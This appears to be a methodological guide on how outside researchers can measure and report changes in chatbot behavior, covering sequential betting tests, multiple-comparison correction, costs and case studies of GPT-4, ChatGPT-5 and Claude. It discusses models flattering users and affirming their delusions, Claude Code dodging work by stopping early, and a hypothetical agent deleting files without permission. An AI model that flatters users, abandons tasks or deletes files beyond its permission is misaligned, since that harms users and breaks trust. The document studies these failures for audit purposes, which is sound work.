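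Suppose the standard requires a chatbot to correct at least 80% of false claims on every major topic. The researcher starts with $1 and bets that the true rate on the chosen topic is 60%. Each agreement with a false claim multiplies the money by 0.4/0.2, or 2. Each correction multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the chatbot corrects exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75, which is 1, so the researcher can't make the money grow on average by choosing topics.

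The researcher can switch from history to medicine at any time, and the money carries over. Four corrections on history reduce the starting $1 to 32 cents, and the researcher then has to win back the loss on medicine, so the unsuccessful part of the search counts against the final result. If the chatbot meets the standard on every topic, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the researcher stops. Seven agreements and six corrections are enough to reach $20 from $1. An ordinary p-value lacks this protection, because someone who checks it after every output and never stops is certain to see it fall below 0.05 eventually.

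Fixed odds are wasteful if the true rate is far from 60%, so Zhou and colleagues also tried versions that adjust the odds as results come in and allow for a slow start. They simulated an AI system that failed on some chemistry questions from GPQA, a hard science test. Adaptive auditors found the problem much more often than those that followed a fixed plan. When the location of the weakness was known in advance, an auditor needed as few as 15 to 25 observations.

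They also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. Its overall agreement with human readers was 88%, but this ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The threshold was 83%. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the categories, yet it concentrated on those with low agreement.

Zhou and colleagues define a second test for systems that seem to pass, and they interpret a pass cautiously. In the simulation, auditors with fixed plans often passed a system that had a failing group. Those passes showed only that the plans had missed the group.

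The hardest assumption for an outside researcher to meet is that each case is drawn at random from the chosen group. A researcher can choose medicine as the group, but can't then pick the most tempting medical claims by hand. The scores also have to be correct. Even when these assumptions hold, the method shows only that some group is below the threshold. It doesn't identify the group, estimate its rate or show that an update caused the problem, so a report of a shift would still need a new comparison with the earlier version.

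### What to disclose about the search

Vaccaro's template for registering a study in advance includes how many versions of the prompt the researcher tried in pilot work, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 wordings is normal when designing a study, but the reader needs to know about it because the researcher may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer. The template also covers the exact prompts, the scoring rule, and how the researcher handles refused or garbled replies, which are easy to leave out when they spoil a result.

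In a flaw report this can take a few sentences, such as: "The search covered 40 behaviors in two versions of one chatbot, with 50 prompts each and one scoring rule. Agreement with false claims rose most. We ran the test in this report once, on 200 new prompts. Results for the other 39 behaviors are attached." A researcher who didn't keep count should say so and rely only on the fresh test. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that presenting an exploratory finding as a planned one makes people overconfident in it, even if nobody meant to mislead.

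A developer may not be able to tell whether a test ran only once. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that a released model is always available, so a researcher can run every test first and then register the plan that worked. They suggest registering the plan and then running it on the next model released, which nobody could have tried beforehand.

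One study tested whether false effects carry over from one model to the next, using questions where the right answer was "no effect". In one task, models were asked which peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, and presumably none were. Seven combinations of prompt and settings had produced a false effect on the previous model, and only one still did on the next. Across all 20 models in the study, about 73% of the false effects failed to carry over. That figure is weaker evidence for the other task, which compared people's calorie intake on two days and counted 53 of 100 answers in one direction as an effect. If models guessed at random, they would reach 53 about 31% of the time, and the next model would then fall short 69% of the time.

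A flaw report is usually about one particular model, so the researcher can't wait for another model to test. But a researcher who tracks a chatbot over time can register the prompts and scoring rule before an update arrives. Otherwise, the developer can draw its own sample of false claims and rerun the comparison, which takes little effort if the report describes where the claims came from.

Vaccaro also answers an objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes a hidden search easy. That seems right, but the low cost also means that a fresh test takes little more time or money than registration, and for most flaw reports the test is more convincing.

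### Does strict correction hide real harms?

Correcting for multiple tests makes real shifts harder to detect. With 200 prompts, the paired study had a 92% chance of detecting a true 10-point rise. If that test is one of 40 and the researcher applies Bonferroni, the chance drops to about 54%. Reaching 80% power with the correction takes about 295 prompts, compared with 140 for a single test. Correcting for 40 tests therefore takes roughly twice as many prompts, which is a substantial increase but often feasible.

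Large effects usually survive correction for multiple comparisons. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested whether instructions in the prompt change how safely AI agents use software tools. Of its 18 planned comparisons, 16 remained significant after Bonferroni correction, with shifts of 21 to 57 points. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) studied when models flag errors in earlier work. It found an effect in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task before correction, and in 9 after Holm correction.

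The objection is much stronger for rare and serious harms. Suppose a chatbot gave 1 dangerous answer in 2,000 unrelated conversations before an update and 8 in another 2,000 after it. The p-value is about 0.04, which wouldn't be significant after correction for even two tests. Yet if the estimate is right, the update added 3,500 dangerous answers per million such conversations. A result that isn't significant after correction doesn't show that the update was harmless, any more than an ordinary nonsignificant result does.

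The researcher can still send such a finding, labeled as an unconfirmed lead, with its uncorrected p-value and an account of the search. *Mind the GAP* similarly leaves its unplanned analyses uncorrected and labels them exploratory. The developer can then test that one behavior on far more conversations than an outsider could.

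## How have past outside reports of changed behavior held up?

Even after every correction for searching through many comparisons, a finding can measure something other than what was reported. In the four well-documented cases below, people outside a company reported that a model had changed. These cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how often such reports turn out to be right.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

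By the summer of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which were both available as dated snapshots through OpenAI's API. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version.

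The drop is estimated very precisely, with a 95% interval of about 93 to 97 percentage points even if the two sets of answers are treated as unpaired, but all 500 numbers were prime.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the other direction, so its score on the original test, which used only primes, had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though both would score 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. The original test therefore couldn't distinguish a loss of skill from a change in the model's default guess.

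The models' written working didn't show much skill either. In one answer, the March version listed every possible prime factor of 19997 and then wrote that none divided it, without doing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study contained no evidence of lost capability. In their account, a model gets its capabilities mostly from its long and expensive initial training, while developers regularly change its behavior with cheaper fine-tuning.

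Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. If its results on the primes stayed the same, the March version must have got about 70% of the composites right, so it wasn't calling everything prime. The new composites included some easy ones, such as 4323, which is divisible by 3, though the March version got that one wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such numbers, which probably explains why they found the versions equally bad. So GPT-4 did get worse at this task as users would have experienced it, but by about 33 points rather than 95. The June version had also mostly stopped working through the problem, with an average answer of 4 characters, compared with 821 in March.

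A test of programming had a similar flaw. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy problems to LeetCode, a website that runs and checks code. The site accepted 52% of the March version's solutions and 10% of the June version's. But the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the site couldn't run code with those marks. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the site accepted 70% of the June solutions, compared with 52% of the March ones. With only 50 problems, that gain could be due to chance (an unpaired confidence interval runs from about −1 to 37 points), but it isn't evidence of a decline.

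The prompt had asked for "the code only", though, and any business that fed GPT-4's output straight into another program would have seen its system break in June. The 10% figure was a valid measure of whether GPT-4 followed that instruction, but not of whether it could program. Researchers use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed it in a later talk as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models. A confidence interval does not account for this problem, because it covers only sampling error.

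Some of the study's other findings held up better, because the tests measured the behavior the claims described. Chen and colleagues hand-labeled answers to 100 sensitive questions that models aren't supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. It also answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering the poll questions, but 27% of its opinions changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed between runs, so ordinary variation can't explain the shift.

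OpenAI denied that it had made GPT-4 worse, but acknowledged in a blog update that while most metrics had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" (quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Many users had suspected OpenAI of cutting quality on purpose to save money. The study offered no evidence of that, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers weren't suggesting it.

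### One name, two versions of ChatGPT-5

The March and June snapshots of GPT-4 had different names, so testers could tell which version they were using. Other API names are aliases, which the model's developer can redirect to a new version at any time. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested this alias in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August run by SpiralBench, an existing benchmark whose creator, Sam Paech, also worked on the new study. In each 20-turn conversation, another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user open to delusional thinking. The conversations started from 14 prompts about conspiracies, signs of mania, AI consciousness and similar topics. GPT-5 checked each reply for four helpful behaviors, such as pushing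 back or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. It rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

In August, the judge found about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, Kirgis and colleagues report, the imbalance was of the same order of magnitude but favored helpful behavior. Two human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found a smaller imbalance in the same direction, with an average total strength per turn of 5.05 for helpful behaviors and 1.95 for harmful ones.

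The October run had 280 replies but only 14 independent conversations, so Kirgis and colleagues were right to calculate their intervals from the differences between conversations. As Kaplan points out, they don't state how small a shift they could have detected, but that matters less for a reversal this large. The choice of prompts is also unlikely to explain the reversal, because both runs used the same 14.

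A bigger worry is that different people did the two runs, so the setup could have changed along with the model. The best evidence against this is that GPT-4o scored about the same in both runs. A change in the simulated user or the judge would probably have affected its scores too.

The reversal appeared in API tests, but most people talk to ChatGPT through its website or app. Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants hold the same conversations on the ChatGPT website, copying each message by hand. GPT-4o's harmful behaviors had a total strength of 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 on the website, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the opposite direction, with slightly more harmful behavior on the website. Nobody had run the website test in August, so the study can't show whether ordinary users saw the same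 reversal.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with an October 3 update, which the company designed to respond better to people in distress. On a test of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. On a test of unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

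The dates fit the outside result closely, but the link between the two is an inference. OpenAI's figures probably exaggerate the improvement for typical users, because the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The addendum also gives no sample sizes or intervals for these tests. But OpenAI knew exactly which two versions it was comparing, and could test them on much more than 14 prompts about delusions. Of 13 categories of disallowed content, 12 improved and one (extremism) got very slightly worse.

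Kirgis and colleagues' October result would have been much harder to interpret without the August test, so their conclusion that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a company can change a model overnight under the same name seems too strong. With an alias, though, a researcher can't go back and rerun the baseline, so anyone who wants to detect a future change has to test the model now and keep the full outputs.

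### Complaints that came before any measurement

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had gotten worse. The users had no common set of prompts, no baseline and no scoring rule. By the standards of the earlier sections, their complaints were very weak evidence, and Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent, and in late August the company opened an investigation.

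The investigation found three separate bugs, which Anthropic described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025):

- From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- From August 25, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally made the models produce words that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
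- A change deployed at about the same time exposed a fault in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. The model could then lose its most likely next word from consideration.

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

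An outsider would have found the early stage of the misrouting very hard to measure. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally failed a certain kind of task 10% of the time and misrouted requests failed 30% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise from 10% to 10.16%. To have 80% power to detect that increase with unpaired samples, a researcher would need about 560,000 outputs from before the change and as many from after it. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the rate would rise to 13.2%, and about 1,600 outputs from each period would be enough.

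Even those numbers are right only if the outputs were independent, and they were not. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request went to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A researcher who ran 1,600 prompts in a few sessions could have seen far more bad answers than average, or almost none. This also explains why users' reports contradicted each other. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and this bug did not affect the rest.

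A single genuine transcript was good evidence of the second bug, because a working model almost never inserts a Thai greeting into an English answer.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem. The company says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so tests that score only the final result miss them. Its privacy rules also restricted engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback. User reports filled some of these gaps. For example, after Anthropic had removed the third bug from one model, it noticed complaints about Claude Opus 3 that matched the same bug, and it reversed the change there too.

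So the people who complained were right that something was wrong, but neither their complaints nor Anthropic's account included an estimate of how much worse the answers were. The 0.8% and 16% figures are shares of requests that went to the wrong servers, not of bad answers. Anthropic also denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, a claim outsiders cannot check.

### A measured complaint about Claude Code

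In 2026, the GitHub user benvanik published *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1. The files contained 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). Claude produced the analysis. TechRadar credits the same figures to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD.

The main claim was that Claude had begun to think less before acting, and that the quality of its work had collapsed as a result. These are some of the figures:

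| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |

With this many tool calls, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. But the user's work also changed between the periods compared. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in early March ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. A drop in files read per edit could reflect worse behavior by the tool or a different kind of work.

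The baseline was also unstable. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, so the "good" period covered only two weeks. Claude read 21.8 files per edit in the first few days of that period and 6.3 in the next full week. The size of the decline therefore depends heavily on where the baseline starts.

Another figure came from a script that blocked Claude when it tried to stop early or avoid responsibility, by looking for phrases such as "should I continue?". The script caught 173 cases after March 8 and none before. But the user had written it in response to the problem and added each phrase after a specific incident. Unless the user also ran it over the old sessions, it may have caught none before March 8 only because it wasn't running yet.

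The analysis attributed the decline to a change that hid Claude's thinking, because that change spread the same week the user noticed the decline. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that the change affected only the display, not how much Claude thought, but had probably influenced the analysis. He acknowledged two other changes that did affect thinking. Since February 9, the model had decided how long to think, and on some turns it didn't think at all. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium.

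Later in April, Anthropic published a fuller explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It confirmed three faults in the product, and said that the API was unaffected:

- On March 4 it lowered the default effort, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff". It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on April 10.
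- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed this on April 20, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them.

This supports the general complaint but only part of the measured decline. The user's data end on April 1, so they can't reflect the third fault and cover less than a week of the second. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first fault. Letting the model decide how long to think, the February release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, or the change in the user's own work may explain the earlier drop. Neither side published evidence that can separate these explanations.

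The user could have run a much better test of the March 4 change, because Claude Code still let people choose high effort. They could have taken 100 programming tasks from earlier sessions, restored the code to its original state, and run each task once at medium effort and once at high. This paired comparison would have kept the work the same and measured whether the finished code was correct, instead of how many files Claude read.

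### What settled each case

| Case | Outside evidence | Baseline | Scoring | What the later evidence established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 500 prime numbers, plus other tests | Dated March snapshot | Right or wrong answers | Habits changed; most of the apparent loss of skill came from the choice of numbers |
| ChatGPT-5, 2025 | 14 conversations of 20 turns | August run under the same name | GPT-5 as judge | The model behind the name very probably changed |
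| Claude, 2025 | Complaints | None | None | Three bugs; effect on answers not measured |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 234,760 tool calls | Two earlier weeks of different work | Counts from session logs | Three faults in the product; earlier decline unexplained |

The 14 conversations are better evidence of a change than the 234,760 tool calls, because the conversations used the same prompts throughout and included a second model as a control.

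Other researchers could settle most of the argument over GPT-4 without OpenAI's help. Chen and colleagues had released their prompts and the models' answers, and both snapshots were still available, so Narayanan and Kapoor could add the missing composite numbers within two weeks. They thanked Chen and colleagues for making the study so easy to reproduce, and noted that OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months, so the same criticism might have been impossible to test a year later.

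In the other three cases, the developer had information that no outsider could get. OpenAI knew which version the alias pointed to on each date. Anthropic knew how many requests had gone to the wrong servers, and could remove one line at a time from Claude Code's instructions to see which one caused the problem. Outsiders testing a finished product can't easily isolate causes like these, particularly when several changes overlap and each affects different users.

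But the developer's first answer was not always reliable. In both Claude cases, Anthropic's tests initially failed to reproduce real faults. In 2026, several weeks of testing had found no decline from the instruction to keep answers short, and only a broader set of tests revealed the 3% drop. Anthropic's two accounts don't give the minimum detectable shift for the tests that missed the faults. If a company says it could not reproduce a reported flaw, the researcher can reasonably ask for that figure, the test settings and the number of outputs tested.

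## How can a researcher with a small budget meet the standard?

An outside researcher who tests a chatbot on short questions can usually afford the outputs, and the larger expense is the time it takes to read them. AI agents are different, because a single run can cost dollars instead of a fraction of a cent and take half an hour to check. A researcher can estimate the total before starting:

total cost = (prompts × versions × runs × price per output) + (judged outputs × price per judgment) + (hand labels × cost per label)

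Developers charge by the token, with one price for what a model reads and a higher one for what it writes.

### Two studies at current prices

In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and its successor GPT-6.2 Sol both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Since both versions are on sale, an outsider can compare them directly. If a researcher sends 200 prompts of 100 tokens to each version, and the answers average 500 tokens (about 375 words), each output costs about half a cent and all 400 cost $2.08. If the models also reason for 2,000 tokens before each answer, the total is about $10.

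Labeling all 400 outputs by hand, at a minute each, takes nearly seven hours, or about $170 if the labeler earns $25 an hour.

Now suppose that each of the 200 prompts starts an agent run of 100 steps. The agent begins with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,000 more from its tools. Because the model rereads the whole history before every step, it processes about 7.9 million input tokens in a run whose transcript is only about 154,000 tokens long. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for text it has recently stored (*caching*), so a run costs about $1.66. Without caching, it would cost about ten times as much.

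| | 200 short prompts, two versions | 200 long agent tasks, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $660 |
| Outputs from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | $9 | $3,800 |
| Labels from a cheap judge | $0.60 | $62 |
| Hand labels by one person | 7 hours ($170) | 200 hours ($5,000) |

The judge in the table is Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's *Pricing* lists at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The 200 hours allow 30 minutes for each agent run, which is only enough to skim the full transcript, since it is as long as a novel.

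So the price of outputs is no longer a good reason to send a developer two transcripts instead of a rate. Even a more careful study, with a 50-prompt pilot, a null test on 200 prompts and a main comparison on 300, needs 900 outputs and costs about $5 before labeling. But the agent study costs over $5,600 with the cheaper models, which is more than most people can spend on a flaw report.

Agent costs also vary widely. In Anthropic's worked example, an hour-long coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 70.5 cents, so 400 such sessions would cost $282. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents. If one such job cost $100, 400 of them would cost $40,000.

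Discounts for delayed answers are of limited help. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that it can process in batches, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the same discount. This saves a dollar on the short study and would save hundreds on the agent study. But each step of the agent study depends on the previous one, so the researcher would have to wait for a new batch at every step. Anthropic's hosted agents have no batch mode.

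### Savings that cost no evidence

The first step is to give both versions the same prompts. In the running example, this pairing cut the study from 580 outputs to 280. For the long agent tasks, 300 fewer runs would save about $500 in fees and 150 hours of reading. The benefit may be smaller for agents, though, because chance affects every step, so two runs of the same task can end differently even with the same version.

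The next step is to spend outputs on distinct prompts before repeating any. This advice changes somewhat when new prompts are expensive. A false claim takes a few minutes to write, but an agent task may need a working website or a folder of realistic files. If ρ measures how alike the outputs from one task are, the most precise estimate of a rate for a given budget comes from about this many runs per task:

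runs per task = √( (cost of a new task / cost of another run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

Suppose a task takes two hours to build ($50) and ρ is 0.4. If a person reads every run, each one costs about $14, and the formula gives about two runs per task. If a program can check the outcome, for example by looking for a deleted file, each run costs $1.66 and the formula gives about seven. Checking by program also removes the cost of human reading, the largest item in the budget, so the best behaviors for a poorly funded researcher to study in agents are those that leave a clear trace.

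A pilot study gives a rough estimate of how many prompts the main study needs. Suppose a researcher gives 30 prompts to both versions and the answer changes on five of them. At that rate, detecting a 10-point shift with 80% power would take about 130 prompts. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of changed answers runs from 7% to 34%, and at 34% the study would need about 260 prompts. A pilot this small can rule out an unworkable plan, but the researcher should plan for more prompts than the pilot's estimate.

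Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) measured both the benefit and the risk of relying on a pilot in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. They designed an audit called IRIS for gateways, which are companies that resell access to many developers' models and might secretly substitute a cheaper one. The auditor asks for random numbers or strings, because models differ in which ones they tend to produce. The auditor first runs a pilot on known models, with up to four queries per test, to measure how quickly the error falls as queries are added, and then fixes the number of queries before contacting the suspect gateway.

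On pairs drawn from six related models, this method met its accuracy target for 87% of pairs, using an average of about nine queries per pair. Dividing the same total number of queries equally among the pairs met the target for only 73%. The pilot moved queries from easy pairs to hard ones but didn't reduce the total.

Zhang and colleagues got weaker results in a harder test, which used answers from 17 commercial endpoints to simulate gateways that replaced 30% of their traffic. They planned for 90% power, but the average power was 73%, and only 17.8% of the pairs that could be tested reached 90%. Each plan relied on about 33 responses, too few to estimate the error rates well. Certifying a low false-alarm rate for their most efficient test also required many reference answers from the genuine model. Even in the best case, 1,000 reference answers supported an audit of only 16 queries, and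 10,000 supported one of 166. Collecting that many makes sense for a service that reuses them, but not for a single report.

### One narrow claim, tested by betting

Testing one version against a stated limit takes far fewer outputs than comparing two versions, partly because only one rate is uncertain. Suppose a developer claims that its agent deletes files without permission in at most 5% of cleanup tasks, and a researcher suspects that the true rate is 20%. An ordinary test could use 27 tasks and reject the claim if the agent fails four or more. It would have an 82% chance of detecting a 20% rate, and less than a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim. The researcher would have to complete all 27 runs before judging the result, and couldn't add more after a near miss.

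A *sequential test* removes that restriction. Zhou and colleagues used betting to search for weak groups, and the same idea works for one fixed claim. The researcher starts with an imaginary $1. Each failure multiplies the money by 4, because a failure is four times as likely at a failure rate of 20% as at 5%. Each success multiplies it by 80/95, or about 0.84, because the chance of a success is 80% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one. The researcher rejects the developer's claim if the money ever reaches $20.

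If the true rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1), and no stopping rule can raise the average final amount from a fair bet above $1. Stopping at $20 would raise it above $1 if the money reached $20 in more than one study in 20, so the false-alarm rate is again at most 5%, however often the researcher checks. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) explain the general result, known as Ville's inequality, in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*.

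A researcher can apply the rule in this example without software. The money reaches $20 if the third failure comes within the first 9 runs, the fourth within 18, the fifth within 27, the sixth within 36, and so on.

The average number of runs needed can be estimated with logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. At a true rate of 20%, each run adds an average of 0.2 × ln 4 + 0.8 × ln 0.842, or 0.14, to the logarithm of the money. Reaching the target of ln 20, or 3.0, therefore takes about 21 runs. The actual average is about 26, because the money usually jumps past $20 instead of landing on it. Half of studies finish within 18 runs and 80% within 36. After 27 runs, the betting test has rejected the claim in 69% of studies, compared with 82% for the ordinary test.

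Betting saves little compared with a well-planned test of fixed size. Its main advantage is flexibility. A researcher who runs out of money after 15 runs can stop, publish the log and let someone else continue from the same amount. With the cheaper models, 26 agent runs cost about $43 and take 13 hours to read, compared with $660 and 200 hours for the full comparison. Most of that saving comes from testing a narrower claim, which doesn't establish whether the behavior is new or how the agent behaves on other tasks.

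A poor guess about the true rate can ruin the test. If the agent actually deletes files in 10% of tasks, twice the claimed limit, and the researcher bets on 20%, the money tends to shrink. Betting on 10% would make it grow, but reaching $20 would take about 145 runs, plus a few because the total usually overshoots $20. Bharti and colleagues avoid guessing by adjusting the bets as results come in. In their analysis, halving the gap between the true and claimed rates still requires at least four times as many outputs.

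Early stopping also exaggerates the rate. At a true rate of 20%, about a quarter of these studies end within nine runs, and in all of those the measured rate is at least 33%. A researcher who stops early can report that the rate is above 5%, but should run a separate batch of fixed size before estimating how far above.

The researcher can also bet on a paired comparison using only the flips, as McNemar's test does. Someone who expects 75% of flips to go toward the behavior multiplies their money by 1.5 for each flip in that direction and by 0.5 for each flip back. In the 200-prompt example, with 28 flips toward the behavior and 8 back, $1 would have ended at about $330. The researcher could probably have stopped well before the last prompt, if the prompts came in random order.

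### How much does stopping early save when the goal is a rate?

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) covers the case where a researcher wants to estimate a rate precisely instead of reaching a verdict on one claim. Hsu and Shekhar simulated new models answering a fixed set of 500 questions. After each answer, they updated an interval that stays valid however often someone checks it, and they stopped once it reached a target width, which ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. To try to reduce the number of questions needed, they also used earlier models' results to pick the most informative ones.

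No method of picking questions was best in every simulation. Random choice was competitive throughout for intervals based on betting. In one experiment, a more elaborate method did much worse than random choice, even though it was given the true chance of a correct answer to every question. It rarely asked some questions, which forced the bets to stay small. The predictions were also less useful when the new model differed from earlier ones, which is when an outsider is likely to suspect a problem.

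Some runs used all 500 questions without reaching the target width, so the option to stop early saved no questions in those runs. Hsu and Shekhar describe their paper as preliminary, and its simulations concern correct answers, not behavioral tendencies. For a small flaw report, it seems sensible to draw prompts at random rather than use the more complicated selection methods.

### Pooling several researchers' results

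Five researchers can each write 40 prompts and together run the 200-prompt study. They have to agree on the model versions, settings and definition of the behavior, and they should check that their prompts aren't near copies of each other. A shared log of every prompt and output lets anyone rescore the results.

The log should also include the groups that found nothing. Otherwise, a report from the only group with a significant result looks like a single well-planned study.

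Betting makes it easy to combine results from groups that tested the same claim on different topics. Bharti and colleagues compare three ways of doing this:

| Final amounts of three groups | Product (needs $20) | Average (needs $20) | Largest (needs $60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4, $5 and $2 | $40: reject | $3.67 | $5 |
| $70, $0.50 and $0.30 | $10.50 | $23.60: reject | $70: reject |

Multiplying the amounts works best when many groups have found weak evidence, but it requires independent data, and a few unsuccessful bets can cancel out a strong result. The average and the largest amount work better when only one topic has a problem. The threshold for the largest amount is $60 because there were three chances to reach $20. The groups have to choose the method before they see the results. Bharti and colleagues present a combined test designed to do well in both situations.

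Rejecting the pooled claim means the rate exceeds the limit on at least one topic, but not necessarily on all of them. A developer who wants to fix the problem still needs the results for each topic.

### Reports from ordinary users

Users generate far more outputs than any researcher could buy, and some users report bad ones. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many harms become visible only when someone analyzes such reports together. The US system for collecting reports of vaccine side effects, for example, focuses on patterns across reports rather than on any single report. Many reporting systems for other products don't deliberately aggregate reports, and they seem to have had little effect beyond the individual cases.

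*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai et al., 2025) applies sequential tests to reports that arrive one at a time, to find groups that experience harm disproportionately often. The test mainly compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose nurses make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and a researcher suspects that they account for 20% of the reports of wrong medical answers. Each report from a nurse doubles the money, and every other report multiplies it by 80/90, or about 0.89. If the suspicion is right, the money will grow from $1 to $20 after about 70 reports.

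That result would show that nurses send a disproportionate share of the reports, but not that they get more wrong answers. Nurses may be better at spotting medical errors. If everyone gets wrong answers equally often and nurses are twice as likely to report them, nurses will send 18% of the reports, close to the suspected 20%. The researcher needs an estimate of how much reporting rates could differ between groups before drawing a conclusion about harm.

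The same problem affects comparisons over time. Complaints may double after an update because the chatbot got worse or because a newspaper wrote about it. A researcher can partly check for the effect of news coverage by seeing whether complaints about unrelated faults also rose.

User reports are especially poor evidence of excessive agreement, because someone who believes a false claim won't complain when the chatbot confirms it. They are much better evidence of visible failures, such as the stray Thai characters in Claude's answers in 2025. For most tendencies, a researcher can best use a cluster of reports to choose what to measure with fresh prompts.

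### Free tools, credits and access

The software for all of this can be free. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, sends prompts to models from different developers, applies a scoring rule and saves a log of each run. The researcher can then put the scores in a table with one row per output and analyze it with *evalci*, which runs on an ordinary laptop. The library includes paired tests, intervals that account for clusters, and Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections.

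A pilot and the formula for paired studies are a better guide to sample size than *evalci*. Its default calculation treats the two versions' answers as unrelated, so for the running example it would give about 290 prompts when a paired study needs only 140, which could make the study look unaffordable. The library also has a simulation that allows for related answers, but its documentation describes the setting that controls this as only indicative.

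Free credits can easily cover the short study. Anthropic gives new users a small amount and says academic and research discounts may be available on request. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given credits to outside researchers who applied. A researcher who accepts credits from the company whose model is being tested should disclose this in the report.

Researchers studying flattery or false agreement usually don't need special access to a model, because they want to measure the ordinary product. Special access is also harder for them to get. Anthropic's verification programs for Claude Fable 5.2 serve people in cybersecurity and the life sciences, whose legitimate requests might otherwise trigger the model's safeguards.

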